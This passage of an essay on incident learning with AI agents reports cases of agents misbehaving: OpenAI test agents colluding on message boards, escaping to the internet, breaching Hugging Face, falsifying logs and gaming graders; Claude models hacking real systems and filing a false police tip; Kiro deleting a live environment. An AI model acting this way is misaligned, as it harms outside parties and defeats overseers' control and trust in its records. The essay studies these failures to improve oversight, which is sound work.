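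John Allspaw applies the same doubt to incident reviews. In the question-and-answer session that Salter published, somebody said AI had saved a lot of time in reviews by sifting data and building timelines. Allspaw replied by citing a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers predicted AI would make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

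Allspaw also asked what the AI leaves out. Every timeline reflects its author's choices about which events matter. An engineer who builds one by hand sees the events she discards and may later realize that one of them was important, but if she receives a finished timeline, she doesn't know what is missing. Allspaw's colleague Beth Adele Long adds that responders can quickly judge a colleague's terse remark during an incident because they know from experience whom to believe, but they need much longer to assess a long block of text from an AI.

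The slowdown finding is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
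| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they were unwilling to do by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have added to the problem. METR (2026) thinks AI now probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't say by how much.

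Allspaw's caution still holds after this correction, because it rests on the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the first developers believed and what METR measured. Malhotra may be right that Claude saves him an hour at ten in the evening, but his impression is weak evidence for it. The caution applies equally to Palcuie's fears. If people can misjudge how long their own work takes, they can also misjudge how much they are learning or forgetting, in either direction. Long suggests piloting an AI tool and asking the engineers what they think. This is a good way to find out whether the tool annoys them, but a poor test of whether they still understand their system.

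METR has since tried a design that nobody has a reason to refuse, because everyone gets an AI model. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot can't show how well people would have done alone.

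To test how well its engineers diagnose incidents unaided, a company would have to ask them to work without AI, which METR's developers refused to do. One of those developers compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That reluctance could come from impatience rather than lost skill. But if the test were voluntary, the engineers who relied most on the agent would probably be the most likely to decline, and the company would underestimate any loss of skill.

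## Investigations of incidents caused by companies' own agents

After a serious failure, a company has to reconstruct who saw what and when, including people who would have declined to take part in a test. Between December 2025 and October 2026, agents at Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic did harmful or unwanted things that became public, and each company had to account for them. Most of these agents were taking tests rather than answering alerts, but people still had to notice what had happened, explain it and change something. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI did much of the reading.

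### Three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Many of them found one another through an improvised message board on an internal server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its staff had seen signs of trouble three times before.

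| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| June 27 | An alert about network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An alert after the server failed, which led responders to find that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, closed the known routes and told its maker about the flaw; tests resumed on July 7 |
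| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on internal systems | Stopped the test and, a day later, found the link to Hugging Face |

The first two events were near misses. The third was an incident because it took down an internal server. OpenAI dealt well with the part it recognized, since closing the routes and reporting the flaw were second-order fixes for the server. But nobody removed the agents' reason for attacking the server, and on July 8 agents set up a new message board.

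Responders had found the board in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of it or its significance at that time. The information did not reach the people who could have acted on it, much as the people who supplied the linen never heard about the nurses' workarounds. People made these decisions, so the case does not support the idea that human responders would have learned the lesson if agents had not been involved.

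Meanwhile the behaviour was becoming more common. Some of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was available. During training, agents sometimes earned rewards for solving a task by unintended means, which made them more likely to try such means again. When OpenAI later searched the records of one training run, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. An unnoticed near miss in training can therefore make another more likely, whereas one in a factory usually leaves the hazard unchanged.

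Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The alert on July 19 concerned other agent activity inside OpenAI. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect its agents with the attack, and it needed Hugging Face's records to do so.

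Hugging Face also used AI in its response. According to Fortune (2026), it first tried Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A team that could investigate only through one agent would have been stuck.

On June 27 the on-call staff asked whether they had to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and it now expects the people paged about a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also extending software that monitors agents' written reasoning and defining who may halt a test. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it tested the monitoring on an incident whose outcome it already knew. The new default of pausing is probably worth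 more than the earlier alert, because in June an alert reached people who let the agents continue.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, and let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved. The researchers describe their six days of work at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

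The researchers first questioned the evidence. OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every agent it could find that had used the main board. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

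With the fuller records, the researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board and about 700 that had joined the attack. An internal team could have done the same counting, but a company that investigates itself has less reason to go back once it has a plausible account. The researchers had planned to visit for only two days, and they write that each return visit led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

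Wijk and colleagues also reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the exercises' solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on exercises they couldn't solve. A company that believes OpenAI's account will hide its answers better, whereas Wijk and colleagues' explanation will lead it to ask why it set impossible exercises.

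OpenAI's own figures make the second question look important. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

In James Reason's terms, the impossible exercises were a latent condition, and one that had nothing to do with the security of any server.

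The two reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. The falsifications were small, obvious experiments, and the two statements may refer to different logs. But anyone who uses such transcripts as organizational memory has to allow for the possibility that an agent made up some entries.

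The outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI had learned from its warnings. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the agents, but the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's investigation, its planned changes, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Most of what the public knows about May, June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing unflattering facts.

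OpenAI could also remove anything confidential, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Scott Sagan's point about organizations protecting their reputations can thus also apply to an outside investigator who depends on future invitations.

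### When a model reads evidence about itself

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One reading agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

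Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, and it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too bad, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

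Such a bias is worse than carelessness because random mistakes partly cancel out over many transcripts, while a charitable reading skews every summary in the same direction. Reading more transcripts then makes the wrong conclusion look better supported. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They add that Sol was a risky choice of reader because it had cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity.

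The investigators think a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But nobody had 30 years, so without AI they would have had to do a much smaller investigation. The AI's help probably increased what the world learned from this incident, while leaving the investigators less confident in their conclusions.

When the invented shop's retries overload a database, the lesson concerns the shop's software, but an AI lab whose agent breaks into another company also has to learn about the model behind the agent. That model may be running in thousands of other places, and its successors may behave the same way. If the lab relies on the same model to summarize the incident, an error in the model's judgment can affect both the incident and the summary.

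Labs have an advantage over air crash investigators because they can run the same model again, with no memory of the incident, and change one detail. After one of its own incidents, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

Such experiments require access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so it could still allow the experiments later.

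### What Anthropic's searches missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. SecurityWeek reports that in the case Anthropic finds most worrying, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 third parties installed.

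Anthropic announced three of the cases on July 30, after an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling records for METR, and then found a fourth case, dating from January. METR's review helped because it made Anthropic account for its records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

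That is encouraging, but four cases are a weak test of a search. If a search misses a share *m* of such cases independently, it will find all four known ones with probability

(1 − *m*)⁴

A search that missed three cases in ten (*m* = 0.3) would still have a 24% chance of passing this test. The missed cases might also have something in common, for example if Claude consistently excused a certain kind of behaviour.

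Outsiders noticed another incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI published its report on August 4 and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic's assessment followed on October 23, alongside an independent report.

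Anthropic began looking for near misses after these cases came to light. It ran monitors over records of recent tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also installed software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. METR has begun investigating Anthropic's incidents, with what Anthropic calls wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff. The investigation is initially set to last eight weeks, compared with the six days at OpenAI.

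### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and had not forwarded it to detectives. This was a near miss in which a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic prevented harm.

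Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories, including the general one the tip belonged to, submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In another, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It left out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Other labs can therefore learn which behaviours to look for, but less about the conditions that produced them.

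The September search shows how such an event can go unreported. Anthropic was looking for cases as severe as four break-ins, so a form in a spam folder would not have counted even if Claude had read the transcript. The October report used a much lower threshold. Anthropic describes the report as part of an effort to publish more often on how its models behave, so it now seems to consider at least some harmless events worth investigating. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic considered similar events worth investigating before July.

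Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Persistence fits the incident involving data behind a fee. It fits the police tip poorly, because nothing had blocked Claude in that case and its instructions naturally led it to submit forms. Keeping the test off live websites would have prevented the tip, but retraining Claude to give up sooner might not have.

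### "User error" at Amazon

What a company learns from an incident can depend on how it names the cause, as Amazon's case shows most clearly. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December after engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages small but entirely foreseeable.

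In a rebuttal published the same day, Amazon confirmed the interruption and did not deny that an engineer had been using Kiro. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its two regions in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error, not AI error", saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second outage had affected its cloud services.

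Both sides agree that the outage happened, that Kiro was involved and that the permissions were too broad. They disagree about whether Kiro or the permissions caused the outage. Without Amazon's internal postmortem, outsiders can't check why the agent deleted anything, or whether the engineer saw the plan first.

| If the cause is | The investigators will ask | The likely remedy is |
|---|---|---|
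| User error | Why did the engineer have these permissions, and why did nobody review the change? | Tighter permissions, a second reviewer, training |
| Agent error | Why did the agent prefer deletion, and how often does it do so elsewhere? | Tests of the agent, and a block on destructive actions |
| The combination | Why did the agent inherit everything the engineer was allowed to do? | Separate, narrower permissions for agents |

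Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. These are useful second-order fixes for the cause it named. Peer review may also limit what an agent can do, since a reviewer could stop a bad plan whether it came from a person or an agent.

Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same outage, but its argument ignores how much more likely an agent may be to cause one. Suppose an engineer with excessive permissions deletes a live system once in 100,000 tasks, and an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. The agent would be a hundred times more likely to cause an outage on any given task. Calling the outage "user error" gives nobody a reason to measure that difference. It also blames an engineer, which a just culture should do only after asking whether the company had encouraged people to work that way. Amazon sells Kiro, so it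 has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation.

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. That description could narrow the lesson in a similar way, because impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents had already occurred together in May. But OpenAI's plan of action is broader than the description suggests and covers training, monitoring and escalation for many kinds of misbehaviour.

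### What labs have to report

Unlike the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the main laws on advanced AI are concerned with serious harm.

| Law | Deadline for a report | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
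| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A list much like California's |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |

California comes closest to covering near misses with its rule on deception, which doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A company has to report when a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies don't have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

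It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack meets California's threshold. The agents tampered with records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. The company is the first to judge whether the tampering showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The false police tip and Amazon's outage fall well below the threshold.

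The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, covering certain events that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. After negotiations with the governor, the state adopted a definition closer to California's.

Under the EU's code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, a company reporting a serious incident should include any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. This gives companies a reason to keep such data, but they don't have to report a near miss if no serious incident follows. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so the rules may not apply at all to an internal research model like OpenAI's.

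Near-miss reporting at labs is therefore mostly voluntary. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. That process addresses the failure of May and June more directly, because staff had noticed the agents' behaviour but the information had not spread.

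The Decoder reports that METR has called on companies not only to disclose such incidents but also to log them systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The investigations would aim to find out what led the model to act as it did and how its training produced that tendency.

Under a voluntary scheme, the company that looks hardest for incidents may appear the least safe. Similarly, in Amy Edmondson's study, hospital units where staff discussed mistakes openly reported more of them. The aviation system partly protects pilots who report near misses, but none of these AI laws protects a lab that does so, and a published report could help somebody sue the lab.

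A shared system might have helped in 2026. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents had done so too. A responder who knew this on June 27 would have had more reason to stop the test.

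## Evidence on ways to preserve learning

A responder who has heard about an earlier near miss still needs the skill to recognize the next one. Companies can try to preserve that skill by discussing incidents as a team, rehearsing them, leaving some for people to handle, and checking a share of the incidents that agents close. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from other professions or predates AI agents. It can show that a method helps people learn, but not that the method makes up for the learning they lose when an agent does the work.

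### Team debriefs

In a debrief, or after-action review, people go back over a recent event and work out what to do differently, as in a good postmortem meeting. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples, 28 of them from medicine. On average, people and teams that held debriefs performed 0.67 standard deviations better than those in comparison conditions. Excluding three exceptionally large results lowers the figure to 0.54.

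Tannenbaum and Cerasoli translate an effect size of 0.67 into a 25% improvement, which means a gain of about 25 percentile points, not 25% more output. An average team that debriefs would do better than about 75% of teams that don't, instead of better than 50%.

Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average improvement of 0.79. The outcomes included attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, according to QIC-WD's summary, *After-Action Reviews* (2021). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

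Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, aimed to improve rather than judge, discussed a specific event, and drew on more than one source of information. Reading an AI-written postmortem is not a debrief by this definition. The agent's log could still be one of the sources, and the to-dos that Claude leaves in Palcuie's draft postmortems could start the discussion.

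The two reviews disagree about how to run a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect size of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but only two samples clearly had no facilitator. According to QIC-WD, Keiser and Arthur found that teams did better when they led their own debriefs, while individuals did better with an expert. Keiser and Arthur also found that recordings and documents helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that they made almost no difference. A team without a trained facilitator therefore has little reason to delay its debriefs until it finds one.

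Debriefs should mainly protect the team's shared mental model, since people hear what their colleagues believed. The evidence for this is indirect. Debriefs meant to improve the team as a whole had an effect size of 1.20 on team performance, or 0.55 without outliers. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli leave open whether debriefs work by building shared mental models.

Forty of their 46 samples came from simulations. The six from real settings had an average effect of 0.56, which is encouraging, though many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. A bigger problem for on-call teams is that the participants discussed their own actions, and engineers who slept through an incident have no decisions of their own to discuss. Neither review covers debriefs about an AI agent's work. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) covers 91 studies, but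 most treated technology as a side issue, so they offer little guidance on whether AI preparation would help.

### Rehearsed incidents

Drills aim mainly at individual skill. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a drill called the Wheel of Misfortune. A game master picks two engineers to act as the primary and secondary on-call, then announces an alert. The engineers say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. The game master also plays any other team they call, and may steer them away from a false lead. The engineers have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause while their colleagues watch.

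Google's search engineers also practise on real servers. Once a quarter they deliberately damage a cluster, but first everyone predicts how it will behave and explains why. If the team recorded each prediction before the discussion, it could test its shared mental model.

Google's largest exercise, Disaster Recovery Testing, lasts several days and involves hundreds of people. Organizers deliberately keep key experts and leaders out of it. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in the first exercise only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan and discovered that the call could hold only 40. In a simulated power cut, staff who needed diesel for the generators didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure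 sum on his own credit card.

These cases show that drills expose bad records and routines and that people improve at what they have rehearsed, but not that people become better at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. The drills have also caused accidental outages and lost revenue. A company that relies on an agent could borrow the most useful rule and exclude the agent from a drill, to find out who can still work without it.

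Successful drills can eventually be automated, and then they no longer exercise anyone's judgment. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes tests that Google once considered too risky to run. Engineers made the company safer by fixing the underlying weaknesses so thoroughly that software now runs the tests automatically.

Commercial simulations are easier to arrange. *Introducing Rootly Academy* (Kalache, 2026) describes 15- to 30-minute drills that Rootly offers with Uptime Labs. Engineers handle an outage at an invented online shop, using the chat and monitoring tools they would use at work, while AI plays customers and colleagues. Experienced incident commanders then spend 5 to 10 minutes telling them what went well. Because the shop is invented, the drills can teach communication and coordination but can't correct engineers' mental models of their own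 services. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its trainees handle real outages better.

Airlines rehearse far more. A captain's six-monthly training can take two days in a simulator, according to Flying's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too*. The kind of practice also matters, as Landman and colleagues (2018) found in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour in a simulator practising engine and rudder failures. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same failures in blocks. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with changing wind and timing, and did not know at first what would go wrong.

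All 20 pilots then faced a combination of failures they had not practised. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. That first group had taken longer to identify faults during practice, so an instructor judging by speed would have preferred the less effective method.

The groups were small, and the test came shortly after the practice in the same simulator, so the result doesn't show whether the skill would last six months. It may explain why practice with puzzling instruments had not helped the pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested, if that practice was predictable. For on-call teams, re-enacting a postmortem that everyone has read is probably poor training. Even Google's guide says people will always learn more from real outages than from hypothetical ones.

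### Work kept for people

Airline pilots also have to keep doing some of the flying. In the US, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, though some simulators count. An on-call team could similarly require each engineer to diagnose three incidents a quarter without an agent.

For the hypothetical team of eight engineers, that would be 96 of the 190 routine incidents a year. Each would take 40 minutes instead of the agent's 10, adding 2,880 minutes of disruption. If a minute of a hard incident again costs as much as 20 routine minutes, the practice pays for itself only if it makes the ten hard incidents shorter by an average of

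2,880 / (10 × 20) ≈ 14 minutes

That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The closest evidence is discouraging but weak. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that an earlier randomized trial found no benefit from the same class of AI, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would come to depend on it.

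A less demanding method is to have the engineer write down her diagnosis before she sees the agent's. The agent can investigate at the same time, and the company can show her the agent's answer after a few minutes, or sooner if the incident gets worse.

Researchers have tested this order of work in medicine. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), people interpreted scans of animals. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start were more likely to stick too closely to them, including the errors. But they also felt faster and more confident, and rated the AI as more useful. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes similar research and adds that experts who decide first are less likely to take the AI's advice, even when it is more accurate.

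In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before seeing the AI's | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |

The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, and so could the extra minute per case when doctors answered first. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer may therefore make some repairs worse, and a company would have to accept that to give them practice.

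Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's analysis followed the doctor's answer. The analysis was meant to be independent, but the AI had received that answer along with the case. An on-call agent should therefore finish its own diagnosis before it sees the engineer's.

These trials measured how well people did with AI, but the method's value for learning depends on how well they do later without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this more directly by having participants solve logic puzzles, first with access to a simulated AI assistant and later without it. Those who had asked for help did worse in the later puzzles. Later skill depended less on how often people had asked than on how much they had reasoned for themselves while help was available. This supports making engineers think first, but participants chose how much to reason rather than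 being required to, and a logic puzzle is far simpler than an outage.

### Checking what agents close

Reviews of agent-closed incidents should catch false lessons and unnoticed near misses. Suppose an agent keeps making the same quiet repair, and a person reviews a random share *s* of the incidents it closes. If the fault recurs *r* times, the chance that at least one occurrence is in the sample is

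1 − (1 − *s*)^*r*

| Times the fault recurs | 5% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99% |

A 5% sample will therefore probably miss a fault that recurs ten times. The reviewer also has to notice the problem. If reviewers accepted wrong conclusions as often as Bono's analysts accepted wrong all-clears, 46% of the time, the chance of catching a fault that recurs ten times would fall from 40% to 24%.

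People who review an AI's work may still catch its mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, because it made more errors to begin with.

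Counting repairs would catch repeats more reliably than sampling them. If the agent labels each repair with what it changed, a simple program can send the third identical repair to an engineer. The shop's team would then learn about the growing inventory job on the third night. But the count could miss repeats if the agent gives the same fault different names, so the company still needs a random sample. It also needs to keep the agent's full record, including every query and result, so that reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

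Reviews can provide practice too, if the reviewer diagnoses the incident from the original alert and logs before reading the agent's conclusion. No customers are waiting, so she can work more slowly. She doesn't get to act and see the result, which Bainbridge considered essential to learning, but she thinks more than someone who approves an automatic runbook edit. No operations team appears to have tested whether this preserves skill.

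### When agents work faster than people can review

The time required differs most when agents do a lot of work. The table shows estimates for the team of eight, assuming each review takes half an hour.

| Remedy | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|
| An 18-minute debrief, the average length in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's studies, after each of the 10 hard incidents | 24 |
| A one-hour drill for everyone each month | 96 |
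| Three unaided diagnoses per engineer per quarter | 64 |
| Review of 5% of the 94 incidents left to the agent | About 2 |

The total is about 186 hours, more than the 127 hours of work the agent would save by handling every routine incident. The team would still sleep better and restore service sooner, but a small company that adopts an agent to save staff time will be tempted to skip the training.

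An AI lab has the opposite problem. As its agents do more work, reviewing a fixed percentage of it quickly becomes impossible. Five percent of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would be 24 million, and reviewing them at half an hour each would occupy about 6,000 people for a year. Drills and unaided diagnoses take time in proportion to the number of engineers, so they take no longer when agents do a thousand times as much work.

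A lab could instead review a fixed number of incidents, chosen at random. A sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 3% of incidents, whether the agents closed 2,000 or 200,000. But random samples are almost useless for finding very rare events, such as the four break-ins Anthropic found. A lab has to select these cases by what the agent did, such as using credentials it was not given or altering a log, and debrief the people involved even if no harm followed.

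Drills suit labs particularly well because a lab can stage realistic failures. It could plant a fault in a small training run and ask a researcher to find it without an agent. It could also give on-call staff an ambiguous alert about agents sharing a message board and see whether they pause the test. Landman's results suggest varying these exercises so that staff can't guess what is coming.

When a model reads transcripts for investigators, they could also read selected passages themselves and write down what they think the agent was doing before they see the model's summary. They could then compare their own view with the summary, which might be as charitable as GPT-5.6 Sol's.
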